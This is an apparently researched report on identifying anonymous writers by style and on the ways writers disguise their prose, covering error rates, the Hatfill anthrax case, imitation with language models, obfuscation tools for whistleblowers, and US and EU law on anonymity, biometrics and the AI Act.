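$$\text{cost}=\tfrac{1}{2}(S+D),\qquad S=\text{mean of }\log_2(1+1/LR),\qquad D=\text{mean of }\log_2(1+LR)$$

S is the average over the same-author pairs and D is the average over the different-author pairs. Lower scores are better, and a system that always returned a ratio of 1, which favours neither side, would score 1. For a single pair, a ratio of 100 counts as about 0.01 if the two texts have the same author, but as 6.7 if they don't. The score therefore penalises confident false matches far more than a simple count of errors does. There is still no agreement on what score is good enough for court.

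The raw scores from LambdaG, an authorship verification method, can overstate the evidence when texts are long or repetitive. Barlow and colleagues propose adjusting the score with a fixed correction instead of collecting pairs of texts for calibration. Across 15 collections, from academic papers to text messages, the better version of their correction beat the standard calibration in about 45% of tests. When it lost, it was within 5% of the standard method more than half the time. This could make careful reporting easier, but the analyst still has to choose which other people's writing LambdaG compares with the disputed text.

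### Why the tools confuse people

Manolache and colleagues examined some of the Agora pairs that their model had attributed to the same author. In one false match, both writers used strings of exclamation marks and wrote "u" for "you". In another, both discussed the same drug, but one offered free samples to reviewers and the other described a disappointing experience.

Some of the correct matches shared the same sort of features. One pair of posts mentioned the same seller, the same drug and deliveries to Australia. Another pair discussed encryption and Whonix, an operating system designed around Tor. The researchers could only suggest which features had influenced the model, but they warned that shared names may lead to false matches.

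The Whonix match was right, and perhaps few people on a drug forum discuss such software. But on a forum about online privacy, a large share of users might write "encrypted" and "whonix" every week. A tool that had learned on Agora to treat these words as a sign of one author could wrongly match many of these users with each other. At-risk users would be especially exposed to this mistake because they have good reasons to learn about the same few privacy tools and ask for help with them.

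These tools can also make mistakes when several people share an account, for instance to run a drug business. The training data then labels their posts as one author's work, which trains the model to ignore real differences between people. In an investigation, a match with a shared account can't establish which user wrote a particular message, so someone who helped with deliveries could be blamed for a colleague's threat.

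People with several accounts cause the opposite error, but this probably has little effect on VeriDark's overall scores. The test set had about 600 Agora authors, and even if each had a second account among them, only about one random pair in 600 (0.17%) would have the wrong label. That is small compared with a false positive rate of 15%, but larger than a rate of 0.1%. So forum data with unverified accounts can't show that a tool's false positive rate is low enough for a big search.

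Errors are more likely when the genre changes. The model trained on fan fiction judged only about 68% of Agora pairs correctly, so its flags would be much weaker evidence than those in the example above. Uneven reference texts can also lead a tool to flag a particular innocent person. If the company has formal reports by one engineer and only hurried emails by another, a formal memo may look more like the first engineer's work even if the second wrote it.

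General-purpose models can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 five separate times who had written each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same answer every time for 404 of them, and 94 of those answers, nearly a quarter, were wrong. Asking again is a sensible check, but getting the same answer doesn't prove that it is correct.

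### Non-native writers and dialects

People who share a first language or dialect also share writing habits. Russian has no word for "the", so native Russian speakers may leave it out in English. A tool trained mostly on writing by native English speakers may treat the omission as a personal quirk and wrongly attribute two Russian speakers' texts to the same person. "Devil strip", the expression in the ransom note, is extremely rare in American English as a whole, but it can't distinguish between suspects who all grew up in Akron.

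An average error rate can hide the harm to a small group. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 1% of non-native writers and 0.05% of everyone else. If non-native writers are 5% of the people searched, the overall rate is about 0.1%, even though their risk is 20 times as high as everyone else's.

Manolache and colleagues didn't measure errors separately for people writing English as a second language, but language models do use signs of non-native English to identify writers. When Desai and colleagues sorted the reasons that models gave for naming peer reviewers, one category was spelling and grammar that seemed non-native. This kind of clue can narrow a search, but it becomes dangerous if the model can name only a few writers with that background and picks one of them.

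Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), whose work Desai and colleagues cite, found that programs for detecting AI-written text were biased against non-native English writers, which makes this concern more plausible. Detecting AI text is related to identifying a person but is a different task, so the size of the bias may not carry over. An agency could measure false matches for each group of writers before using a tool on them.

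### The anthrax letters

Human experts have made serious mistakes too. Donald Foster, an English professor at Vassar College, became famous in 1996 for identifying the author of *Primary Colors*, an anonymous novel about a presidential campaign. According to Smithsonian's *Don Foster Has a Way With Words*, he compared the writing of 35 possible authors and settled on the journalist Joe Klein, who denied writing the book for months before admitting it. Police forces and the FBI began to ask Foster for help. By his own account, linguistic evidence helped direct attention to Eric Rudolph, the Atlanta Olympics bomber, after traditional profiling had focused on an innocent man.

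An FBI profiler called Foster in October 2001, when someone was posting anthrax to journalists and politicians. The attacks killed five people. Foster explained his reasoning in a *Vanity Fair* article, *The Message in the Anthrax* (Foster, 2003). He had very little text to work with. The letter to the NBC news presenter Tom Brokaw had 15 words and a date, and the one to Senator Tom Daschle had 24 words and the same date. Both were shorter than the 200-character minimum that Manolache and colleagues set for forum posts.

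The Brokaw letter told its reader to take "penacilin". Foster thought that an American scientist had misspelled the word on purpose, to pass for a "semi-literate foreign fanatic". But someone who really couldn't spell it would be at least as likely to write it that way, so the misspelling isn't evidence that a scientist wrote the letter. An analyst could also have reached the same conclusion from a correct spelling, by treating it as a sign of medical knowledge.

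Foster had also examined threatening letters from St. Petersburg, Florida. One misspelled columnist Howard Troxler's surname as "Toxler", and Foster wondered whether the writer was used to typing words such as "toxic" and "toxin". He thought the letters looked like the work of a scientist. Laboratory tests then showed that their powder was harmless, and it turned out that someone else had written the real anthrax letters.

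Foster concluded that the killer was an American posing as an Islamic extremist. According to *The Wrong Man* (Freed, 2010), few American scientists knew how to work with anthrax, and Foster decided that one of them, Steven Hatfill, was the likely culprit. Hatfill was a doctor who had worked at the army's main laboratory for infectious diseases. The government had already named him as a "person of interest", and Foster's article backed that suspicion with the authority of an expert who had been right before.

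Hatfill sued for libel. RCFP's *Defamation lawsuit over anthrax story can continue* (2005) reports that a federal judge let the case proceed in November 2005, finding that readers could take the article to mean that he had committed the murders. She didn't decide whether Foster's claims were true. The two sides settled in early 2007. Zavareei's *Dr. Steven J. Hatfill’s Defamation Lawsuit Against Vanity Fair and Readers Digest* quotes a statement in which Foster and the magazine's publisher denied meaning to accuse Hatfill and retracted any such implication.

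In June 2008 the Justice Department settled a separate lawsuit by Hatfill for $2.825 million plus $150,000 a year for 20 years, according to JURIST's *DOJ Hatfill anthrax settlement may moot contempt case against reporter Locy* (2008). That year the government also acknowledged that he had nothing to do with the attacks. Salon's *Unlearned lessons from the Steven Hatfill case* (2010) describes how years of investigation and publicity had driven him into near-total seclusion.

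The FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the same army laboratory, had sent the letters. He died before trial. If the FBI was right, Foster correctly described the sender as an American biodefence scientist. But that description also fit many other people, and Foster had no reliable way to choose between them from so few words.

Foster worked largely by interpretation and relied on Hatfill's career as well as the letters, so this case doesn't show how often modern software fails. But an investigator with a software match can make the same mistake of starting with a plausible suspect and then treating every detail of that person's life as confirmation.

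### Framing someone on purpose

The wrong matches so far have been accidents or misreadings, but a writer can also deliberately make a tool point to somebody else, and general-purpose AI models may make this easier. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write two comments imitating each of 565 Reddit accounts, without showing it any samples of the user's writing. They then asked the same model who had written each one.

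| What Opus 5.5 knew about the account | Accounts | Accounts with at least one imitation attributed to the target |
|---|---|---|
| It called the account familiar and could identify its real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| It called the account familiar but could not identify its comments | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| It could identify the comments but did not call the account familiar | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 (0%) |

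The people who are easiest to identify are also the easiest to imitate. If someone forges a well-known blogger's style, an investigator might trust the false match because the model is usually right about such people.

The 45% figure probably overstates the danger of these imitations. The same model wrote and judged the comments, so it may have recognised its own caricature of each person. Desai and colleagues did not test whether the imitations would fool human readers, and a verifier that compared an imitation with the target's real posts might reject it.

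But even a small chance of imitation can weaken strong evidence. The strict tool from the earlier example has a likelihood ratio of 300. If there is a 1% chance that the real author deliberately imitated the suspect, and 45% of such imitations succeed, the chance of a match with an innocent suspect rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%, and the ratio falls to about 55. Among 20 suspects, the chance that the flagged person is the author drops from 94% to 74%. An investigator who suspects a forgery needs evidence that doesn't depend on style, such as records of who had access to the leaked document.

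## Can people who need anonymity disguise their writing?

Changing a text so that its style no longer points to its author is called obfuscation. It can weaken many authorship tools, but style is only one of the things that give a writer away. Suppose the engineer's memo contains this sentence:

> When the valve cracked on the second run, Martin told the three of us still in the control room to log it as a pass.

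She asks an AI model to disguise it and gets this:

> After a valve fractured during the second test, the supervisor instructed the three remaining staff to record a successful result.

Even with her phrasing removed, the company can look up who was in the control room and narrow its suspects from forty to three without comparing anyone's style. She could write only that a manager had a failed test recorded as a pass. That would hide her among everyone who heard about it, but a regulator wouldn't know which test to investigate.

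| Defence | What it changes | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Changing style by hand | Habits the writer notices | Habits the writer doesn't notice, and the facts |
| Imitating another writer | Style, towards a chosen target | The facts, and perhaps an innocent suspect |
| Machine translation | Some of the wording | Much of the original text, and the facts |
| Automatic rewriting | Wording and sentence structure | Facts, opinions and signs of expertise |
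| Having a model write from notes | Almost all of the wording | The facts in the notes, and signs of AI writing |
| Invisible or look-alike characters | How software reads the words | The text as people see it, and the odd characters |
| Removing identifying facts | What the text reveals | Style, and less for the reader to check |

### Disguise by hand

In early experiments, Michael Brennan and Rachel Greenstadt asked people to hide their writing style or imitate someone else's, and collected ordinary, disguised and imitation passages by 45 people. In 2012 Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Greenstadt added passages from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) reports that both kinds of disguise made every authorship method tested much less successful, and only one still performed better than chance. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology*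 (2022) cites another analysis of the original collection, in which precision fell below 5% once the test included imitations.

A disguise can itself be noticeable. The survey also describes a test in which a program correctly identified five of six disguised texts and 22 of 28 undisguised ones. It misjudged about a fifth of the undisguised texts, so an employer couldn't safely treat its result as a sign of guilt.

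These results predate modern language models, which also use a text's content. Disguising a long memo by hand is also slow, and the writer has to keep up the disguise in every later message. When writers in the experiments imitated someone else, the software often attributed the text to that person. If the engineer copied a colleague's style, the company might dismiss the colleague.

### Translation and automatic rewriting

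Writers can try to disguise their style by machine-translating a text into one or more other languages and back again, which changes some of the wording at each step. This may not hide their identity. In 2012, Aylin Caliskan and Greenstadt were already working on identifying who wrote a translated text, and even which program translated it, according to Wang's bibliography.

More recently, *Occluded Oculus* (Dilworth, 2026) tested TraceTarnish, a set of scripts that combines translation, paraphrasing, rewriting in the voice of an invented person, and character tricks. The paper applied these techniques, alone and in every combination, to Eric Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, producing 15 disguised versions. A standard stylometry program then attributed each version to Hughes or one of two other writers. It chose the wrong writer for all eight versions with character tricks and chose Hughes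 for the other seven.

The test was unusually hard for translation and rewriting to beat, because the program's reference texts included the original manifesto, so it only had to match each version with its source. The translated version was 0.43 from the original on the program's distance scale and 0.96 from the next nearest text by Hughes, so translation had changed little. The version in an invented voice was 1.05 from the original. Without the original, the nearest texts would have been one by Hughes at 1.310 and one by a different writer at 1.316, almost a tie. Rewriting may therefore have hidden more of Hughes's style than the result suggests. The engineer's employer wouldn't normally have her undisguised draft, unless she wrote it on a work computer.

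Desai and colleagues tested rewriting against much stronger models. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite every text twice, telling it to make the author's style harder to identify while preserving the content and meaning, and averaged the results. This table shows how often Claude Opus 5.5 named the right author without reference texts or a list of candidates.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
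| Private peer reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Published peer reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting cut accuracy on the private reviews by more than half but made little difference to the research papers, where Argon had to keep the authors' methods, arguments and references to earlier work. When Argon also did the guessing, its accuracy on papers fell further, from 31.7% to 25.0%, so rewriting gave some protection. The large drop for private reviews is less certain than it looks, since only six people wrote all 398.

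Rewriting helped well-known writers least. Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with whoever wrote 34 of the stories. It named the right author for 32 of these before rewriting and for an average of 27.5 afterwards.

The test probably understates the danger to an employee. It didn't use Claude Fable 5.2, the best model at naming authors, on the rewritten texts, and an employer would also have a list of suspects to choose from.

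### Having a model write from notes

A writer can also give a model a list of facts and let it choose the words, so there is no original prose to disguise. Some indirect evidence suggests that this hides people better. Pangram 4.1, a program that detects AI writing, classified 770 of the 1,559 published peer reviews as AI-generated. The models that Desai and colleagues tested named the right reviewer for 1% to 4% of these. Fable 5.2 was right for 3.5% of them, compared with 24% of the reviews that Pangram classified as a mixture and 45% of those it classified as human.

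But this wasn't an experiment in which the same people wrote with and without AI. Reviewers who rely on AI may be less well known, or may contribute few ideas of their own that could identify them. The instructions also asked for a human author, and some replies gave no name because the model classified the review as AI-written. Of the 30 research papers that Pangram classified as AI-generated, Fable 5.2 still named an author of four (13%). A whistleblower's notes would also contain facts that narrow down the suspects.

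A text written this way is usually easy to recognise as AI writing. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. An editor may doubt an anonymous memo that seems AI-written, since anyone can generate a plausible accusation. When a text came from an Anthropic, OpenAI or Google model, Opus 5.5 identified the company 98% of the time. Someone trying to find the writer could use this to work out which company might have a record of the conversation.

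### Invisible and look-alike characters

Writers can alter the characters in a text while leaving its appearance almost unchanged. The Cyrillic letter "о" looks like the Latin "o", but computers store them as different characters, so a program counting the word "for" will miss it when it is spelled with the Cyrillic letter. Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen, but a program may treat a word containing one as a different word.

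In *StegoStylo*, Dilworth (2026) inserted invisible characters into a nine-word sentence, one word at a time. The software's score for matching the result to the original sentence was 0.91 with two altered words, 0.22 with three and zero with seven. In *Hijacking Text Heritage*, Dilworth (2026) tried look-alike letters in an eight-word sentence and again found that altering three words was enough. Dilworth expressed these thresholds as 33% and 37.5% of the words, but one sentence can't establish a percentage for a whole memo. The invisible-character test also measured whether the software could recognise the same sentence, not whether it could recognise the same author.

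*StegoStylo* also describes a trial with a longer passage by Hughes. When Dilworth tested the undisguised passage, the software gave another writer a score of 0.84 and Hughes only 0.51. After TraceTarnish altered the passage, the software ranked Hughes as the least likely of three authors, but this doesn't show much about the disguise because the software also misattributed the original.

Careful text cleaning undoes these tricks. A program can delete zero-width characters and convert look-alikes back to ordinary letters using a published list. Dilworth concedes that such cleaning could neutralise the method and cites research on AI-text detectors in which cleaning easily reversed look-alike substitutions. Dilworth thinks the method can still succeed because many websites preserve unusual characters to support other languages, and many analysts won't bother to clean the text. Dilworth also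 quotes researchers who found no tool that could convert every look-alike automatically.

Those points might help someone hide from a careless search through millions of posts, but they help little against an employer who has one memo and can retype it or run text-recognition software on a photo of it.

Anyone who checks for the odd characters will also see that the writer was hiding something. In the manifesto test, the versions with character tricks were far from every reference text, including those by the writer the program chose. A program able to reject every candidate might have rejected all three. Dilworth compares the problem to Tor, which protects people only if many others use it too. The characters may also disrupt blind people's screen readers, a drawback that Dilworth thinks outweighs the privacy benefit.

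### A tool for whistleblowers

*Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) describes a tool that deals with identifying facts as well as style. It highlights words according to how much they might reveal about the writer. Names, places and dates get the highest warning, while rare or misspelled words get a medium one. The writer can change these ratings, because a detail that looks harmless could identify them if only two people knew it.

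The tool then removes the riskiest words or makes them more general, for example by replacing "car" with "vehicle". For some words, it prevents the language model from using the original or its synonyms, which forces a different phrasing. Finally, the model turns the remaining fragments into neutral prose.

The researchers tested the tool's effect on style using 130 film reviews from each of 62 people. Authorship software identified the writer of 98.81% of the original reviews but only 31.22% after the strongest rewriting, which is still about 19 times the rate of random guessing. According to the paper's summary, the tool preserved up to 73.1% of the meaning, but this figure comes from a smaller model at a gentler setting. It is a similarity score, and the researchers caution that such scores are useful only for comparing one setting with another.

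In a test on 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the tool removed 93% of the details that could identify someone indirectly, but only 53% of direct identifiers such as names and case numbers. It missed some direct identifiers, and the language model put others back with slightly different spelling.

The model also invented details. About one in five rewritten cases contained a new date, and about one in twenty named a person who was not in the original. A false date in a whistleblower's report could make the whole report look false, so the writer must check every line.

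Staufer and colleagues also tried the tool on testimony from a whistleblower in the Hunter Biden tax case. It changed "thousands of hours" to "X amount of time" and "gray hairs" to "grey body covering". The first change removed a clue that the witness had played a leading role, but also evidence of how well the witness knew the case. The tool's language model had only three billion parameters, and current models would probably write better prose, but the writer would still have to decide which facts the report can do without.

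Whistleblowers can leave out some details without weakening their reports. In an invented example by Staufer and colleagues, an employee reports that a manager poured a toxic substance into a clover-leaf-shaped sink. The substance may matter to a court, but the shape of the sink almost certainly doesn't. A German whistleblowers' organisation told the researchers that real reports often include unnecessary personal details. Even the vaguest version of the invented report, which says only that somebody poured a liquid into a "recepticle", contains a misspelling that could point to the employee who wrote it.

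Blacking out names is not enough either. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found that a commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal information failed to protect 74% of the information in one medical dataset. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) points out that visible gaps may also attract attention by showing that a document is sensitive.

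Anonymity also depends on what the reader already knows. *Textwash* (2022) describes a free anonymising program that generally worked well, but small details combined with public information still revealed the identities of some very famous people. Staufer and colleagues report that the program hid 82% of famous people in its original test, but that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, later identified 72.6% of the celebrities on its first attempt. Most whistleblowers aren't famous, but their colleagues know about their working lives much as the public knows about a celebrity's.

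### What a disguise costs

Removing detail makes a report easier to ignore. In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Trapp writes that more than 70% of whistleblower complaints are dismissed or withdrawn without action, and that someone who reports alone is easy to discredit. The article describes how a Harvard laboratory and Psst, a whistleblowing project, looked for ways to let people raise concerns together. Several people's reports can support one another, so each may need fewer identifying details. But a collective report doesn't help someone who is the only witness.

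Rewriting a draft with an online chatbot can also create a new record of it. If the engineer pastes in her draft, the AI company receives her original wording and all of her facts, perhaps from an account in her name, and she has to trust the company to keep them confidential. Dilworth therefore used translation and language models that run on the writer's own computer. The tool by Staufer and colleagues can also work offline, but its optional online lookups could reveal confidential terms. Models that run on an ordinary laptop are usually weaker than the best online ones, so keeping the draft offline may produce a worse disguise.

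A disguise also protects only the texts the writer applies it to, and the engineer can't withdraw what she has already written. If she sent the newspaper an undisguised message last year, a searcher could identify her from that message and then connect it to the new memo through the facts they share. Staufer and colleagues warn that people who trust a tool too much may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

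### Hiding offenders too

Obfuscation, like identification, can be used for harm as well as protection. A drug seller could use it to open a new account without being recognised, and someone making a malicious false accusation could use it to avoid responsibility. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could disguise dangerous information or copied material, but published the code and models.

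The best argument for publishing research on obfuscation is that offenders can already use chatbots to rewrite their texts. Secrecy wouldn't stop them, but it would keep at-risk users from learning which disguises fail. Dilworth adds that individuals and marginalised groups often lack the means to protect their data, while governments and companies have far more power. The free offer of HIATUS's rewriting software excludes at-risk users, so they depend on public tools.

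Publishing a free, easy-to-use tool for disguising writing could also help offenders who wouldn't otherwise have thought to disguise theirs. But rewriting a message doesn't hide a payment or a parcel, so police often have other evidence to follow. The case for publishing is weaker for tools that imitate a particular living person, because when they work, suspicion falls on that person.

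## What does national and European law allow and forbid?

Most laws on anonymous speech decide when a court can make a website, an email provider or a newspaper reveal who somebody is. These laws rarely apply to an analyst who compares a published memo with other writing, because the analyst doesn't need records from any of those organizations. Other rules limit the use of personal data in the comparison, or what an employer or a state may do with the result.

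### The right to leave out your name

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995), Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio, in April 1988. Some didn't carry her name, and the state fined her $100 under a law that required it. The Court struck down the law because it unduly restricted people's ability to publish their views anonymously, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia entry *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*.

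McIntyre gave out the leaflets in person, so anyone there who knew her could have identified her as their source. The ruling stopped Ohio from forcing her to sign them, but it didn't stop other people from working out who had written them. The First Amendment also doesn't bind private employers.

Lower courts later had to decide when an internet company must reveal a user's identity. Dendrite International wanted Yahoo to identify people who had posted about it on message boards, and it alleged defamation and the disclosure of trade secrets. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the trial court let the company seek the identities of two posters who were current or former employees, but refused for a third, John Doe 3. A New Jersey appeals court upheld the refusal in 2001 and set out a test for later cases:

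1. The plaintiff must try to notify the anonymous poster, who gets time to respond.
2. The plaintiff must identify the exact statements it objects to.
3. It must set out a valid legal claim.
4. It must have enough evidence for every element of that claim.
5. The court then weighs the poster's right to speak anonymously against the strength of the claim and the need for the name.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a local politician wanted to identify someone who had attacked him on a blog. The Delaware Supreme Court kept the earlier test's requirements of notice and evidence, and considered its other steps already part of the evidence requirement, according to Skadden's *Trends In Protection Of Anonymous Online* (2018). The plaintiff's claim must be strong enough to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a court can reject a case without a trial. Many states have since adopted a version of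 one of the two tests. In *Mobilisa v. Doe* (Justia), an Arizona trial court applied the two *Cahill* steps to the sender of an anonymous email. A federal appeals court has suggested that the *Cahill* standard may be too strict for commercial speech.

These tests protect against a weak lawsuit. If the engineering company went to court for the newspaper's records, the engineer would get a warning, and the company would have to show that she had probably done something unlawful. If the company instead compares the memo with her emails, she gets no warning and the company needs no legal claim.

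The comparison could also let the company avoid the tests in a later lawsuit, because courts apply them when the defendant is an unknown "John Doe". Once the company has a name, it can sue that person directly and demand her messages through pretrial discovery. It needs some factual basis for naming her, but much less than it would need to win.

American police also face few limits when they analyse public posts. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and courts have generally held that looking at public material isn't a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, partly because those records revealed so much about a person's life. A defendant could make a similar argument about software that links years of pseudonymous posts, but *Carpenter* concerned records held by a phone company, while the posts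 were public from the start.

### What the EU promises whistleblowers

The EU Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. It covers areas such as product safety, transport, public health and the environment, so it might well cover someone who reports a failed safety test.

Article 16 forbids staff who handle a report from revealing the whistleblower's identity to anyone outside the authorised team without explicit consent, with limited exceptions such as a legal duty to tell a court. The same applies to any information from which others could "directly or indirectly" deduce the identity.

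That wording could cover the text of a report itself. If the engineer sends an unsigned report through the company's internal channel, a manager with authorship software could use its exact text to identify her. A compliance officer who forwards the full text instead of a summary has arguably disclosed information from which the manager can deduce her identity. No court is known to have ruled on this, but the argument follows from the law's wording and gets stronger as the software improves.

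Article 16 gives her much less help if she sends the memo to a newspaper. Its duty of confidentiality restricts people who received a report, and the company's investigators did not receive one. They work out her identity from the published text and the company's own files, without anyone disclosing it to them.

The directive gives stronger protection against retaliation. Article 19 bans it, including threats and attempts, and Article 6 extends the protection to people who reported anonymously and were identified later. If the engineer shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted for other, justified reasons.

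But the directive generally protects someone who goes public only if they first reported to the authorities and got no proper response within the time limit, or had good reason to go public straight away, such as an imminent danger to the public. Some countries have separate rules that protect people who go directly to the press. An engineer who went to the newspaper first might therefore not know whether she was protected until a court decided.

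It is less clear whether searching for the whistleblower is itself retaliation. The directive defines retaliation as a work-related act or omission that is prompted by a report and "causes or may cause unjustified detriment". A secret comparison of forty employees' emails might qualify, since its likely purpose is to punish one of them. But the directive's long list of examples, from dismissal to bad references, doesn't include trying to identify a whistleblower.

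In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague he had hired. British financial regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, even though the bank's security team had not identified the sender. The regulators could fine him because senior bankers must follow conduct rules that don't apply to managers in most other industries.

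The directive is also poorly suited to false matches, where the software identifies the wrong person as the whistleblower. It protects colleagues who suffer because of their connection with a whistleblower, which might include a man dismissed because of such a mistake. However, the presumption of retaliation applies only if he shows that he made a report, and he didn't make one.

### What the EU promises journalists' sources

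The European Media Freedom Act (Regulation 2024/1083), most of which has applied since 8 August 2025, requires member states to protect journalists' sources effectively. Article 4 bars states from forcing journalists, or people who work regularly with them, to reveal a source. It also bars states from detaining journalists, searching their offices or putting them under surveillance to identify a source, and from installing spyware on their devices. Exceptions normally need advance approval from a judge or another independent authority.

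These bans all concern pressure on journalists or spying on them. An agency that compares a leaked memo with civil servants' emails does neither, and authorship software doesn't meet the act's definition of spyware, which covers products designed to exploit weaknesses in other products. A lawyer could still argue that a state isn't protecting sources "effectively" if it identifies them by their prose. That is a reasonable reading of the general duty, but a court would probably have to confirm it.

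Article 4 also binds states, not employers, so the journalist has no claim under it if a private company finds the newspaper's source by comparing its employees' emails with the published memo.

### Is writing style biometric data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, may protect the engineer better because it covers the processing of personal information no matter who holds it. How much it protects her depends partly on whether her writing style counts as biometric data. The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their "unique identification". The UK kept this wording after leaving the EU, and the *Biometrics insight report* from the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator, quotes it.

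There is a decent argument that writing style qualifies as biometric data. Choosing "on the left" over "to the left" is a habit, and using software to count such choices is a form of technical processing. According to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, a characteristic becomes biometric data only when it is processed to identify or authenticate someone, and authorship software processes style for that purpose.

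The argument against is that writing differs from the usual examples. Helbing lists voice, gait and the movements people make when signing their names, all of which involve the body. A memo is something a person has produced, and they could have dictated it or had a colleague edit it.

The other difficulty is the phrase "unique identification". Bulgakova (2026), in *Behavioural characteristics as an object of personal data protection*, argues that digitally generated behavioural data generally doesn't identify people reliably enough to meet that standard. The frequent false matches of older authorship tools support that view. But newer models often recognise prolific writers, so style may identify some people but not others. If the legal test depends on reliability, an accurate tool is more likely to fall under the stricter rules than a less accurate one that implicates more innocent people.

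If writing style is biometric data, the GDPR bans processing it to identify someone unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies. The engineer's consent is one exception, but consent to an employer's search for a leaker would hardly be freely given. If style isn't biometric data, the company can rely on its "legitimate interests" unless her rights outweigh them. It must also tell staff how it uses their data, and it must not use old emails for a purpose incompatible with the original one.

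A text's content can make the stricter rules apply even if its style does not. The GDPR also applies those rules to data that reveals someone's political opinions, religion, health or sex life, and much of what dissidents write reveals such information. The GDPR makes an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". A pseudonymous critic has published opinions without revealing whose they are, so anyone trying to identify the critic would have a weak case for relying on this exception.

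Employers have lost cases over analysing communications even when the data was not found to be biometric. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that in 2022 Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop using AI to detect emotions in recorded phone calls, although it treated the voice data as ordinary personal data. The authority wanted interests to be weighed separately for employees, who are in a weak position to object. The same reasoning could apply to an employer that runs authorship software on staff emails.

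The European Court of Human Rights also limits workplace monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), it ruled for a man whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him. It did so because the Romanian courts hadn't properly checked, among other things, whether the company had warned him in advance. A company that secretly compared employees' writing styles would face the same objection, although it could try to meet it by adding a warning to its computer policy.

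Illinois has the best-known state law on biometric privacy in the United States, and its definition of biometric identifiers excludes "writing samples".

### How the AI Act treats text

The European Commission doesn't seem to regard typed text as biometric data, even though the EU's AI Act defines the term more broadly than the GDPR by leaving out the phrase about unique identification. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, software that infers emotions from keystrokes uses biometric data, but software that infers them from written text does not.

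The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat this example and add the word "stylometry". On this view, the rhythm of the engineer's typing is biometric data, but the sentences she types are not.

The example concerns the tone of an article, not its author, so it doesn't settle the matter for authorship analysis. But the AI Act's definition of biometric data doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the data for identification. If typed text isn't biometric when software analyses its tone, it is hard to see why it would be when software tries to identify its author. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the act's preamble says to interpret the term in the light of the GDPR, which would make the purpose of the analysis relevant.

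This example seems to be the closest any European regulator came to a statement on stylometric identification in 2025 or 2026. No known court ruling or formal complaint from those years addresses the subject directly.

The classification matters because the act treats "remote biometric identification" as high-risk. The term means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. Authorship attribution does much the same with writing. The act exempts biometric verification, but only when it is used to confirm that people are who they say they are, as when someone unlocks a phone. Even if writing counted as biometric, a company couldn't use that exemption for authorship verification, since a suspect who denies writing a memo isn't claiming to be its author.

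The AI Act's ban on scraping doesn't protect anonymous writers either, because it applies only to AI systems that build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban doesn't cover other biometric data, such as voice samples. A company that collects millions of forum posts for comparison therefore isn't breaking this rule, though it still has to comply with the GDPR.

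### Police, employers and intelligence agencies

Police software can be high-risk under the AI Act without using biometric data. The high-risk category includes systems that profile people while detecting or investigating crimes. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate personal aspects of someone. The European Commission's draft includes software that singles out potential suspects from the general population or a particular group, such as a system that monitors online posts and uses language and posting patterns to flag possible extremists. Software that searches a forum for the likely author of a threat looks similar.

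A vendor could point to other examples in the draft, which place software that links burglaries or other crimes to the same unknown offender outside the profiling category. A tool that only links two pseudonymous accounts, as VeriDark's models do, might also fall outside it, but a tool that connects an account to a named person probably would not. The distinction is fragile, because an officer who links a secret account to one that mentions the user's job and home town may need no further software to identify the user.

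High-risk systems are allowed, but their developers must meet standards for accuracy, and trained staff must supervise the systems and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. A police force can't avoid these duties by having an officer check the results, because the draft says that human involvement doesn't change the classification.

Employers have more freedom. The act covers systems that monitor or evaluate workers' behaviour and systems that influence dismissals, but the draft excludes monitoring tools that serve "purely and exclusively" to protect property and company assets. A company looking for a leaker would probably say it was protecting confidential information. That argument is weaker if the company intends to dismiss whoever the tool identifies, because software used in dismissal decisions is separately classed as high-risk.

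The classification also depends mainly on what the developer intends a system to do, and general chatbots are not sold as tools for finding leakers. Under Article 25, an employer that uses such a system for a high-risk purpose can take on the developer's legal duties. This rule would be hard to enforce against a manager who pastes a memo into a chatbot and asks who wrote it.

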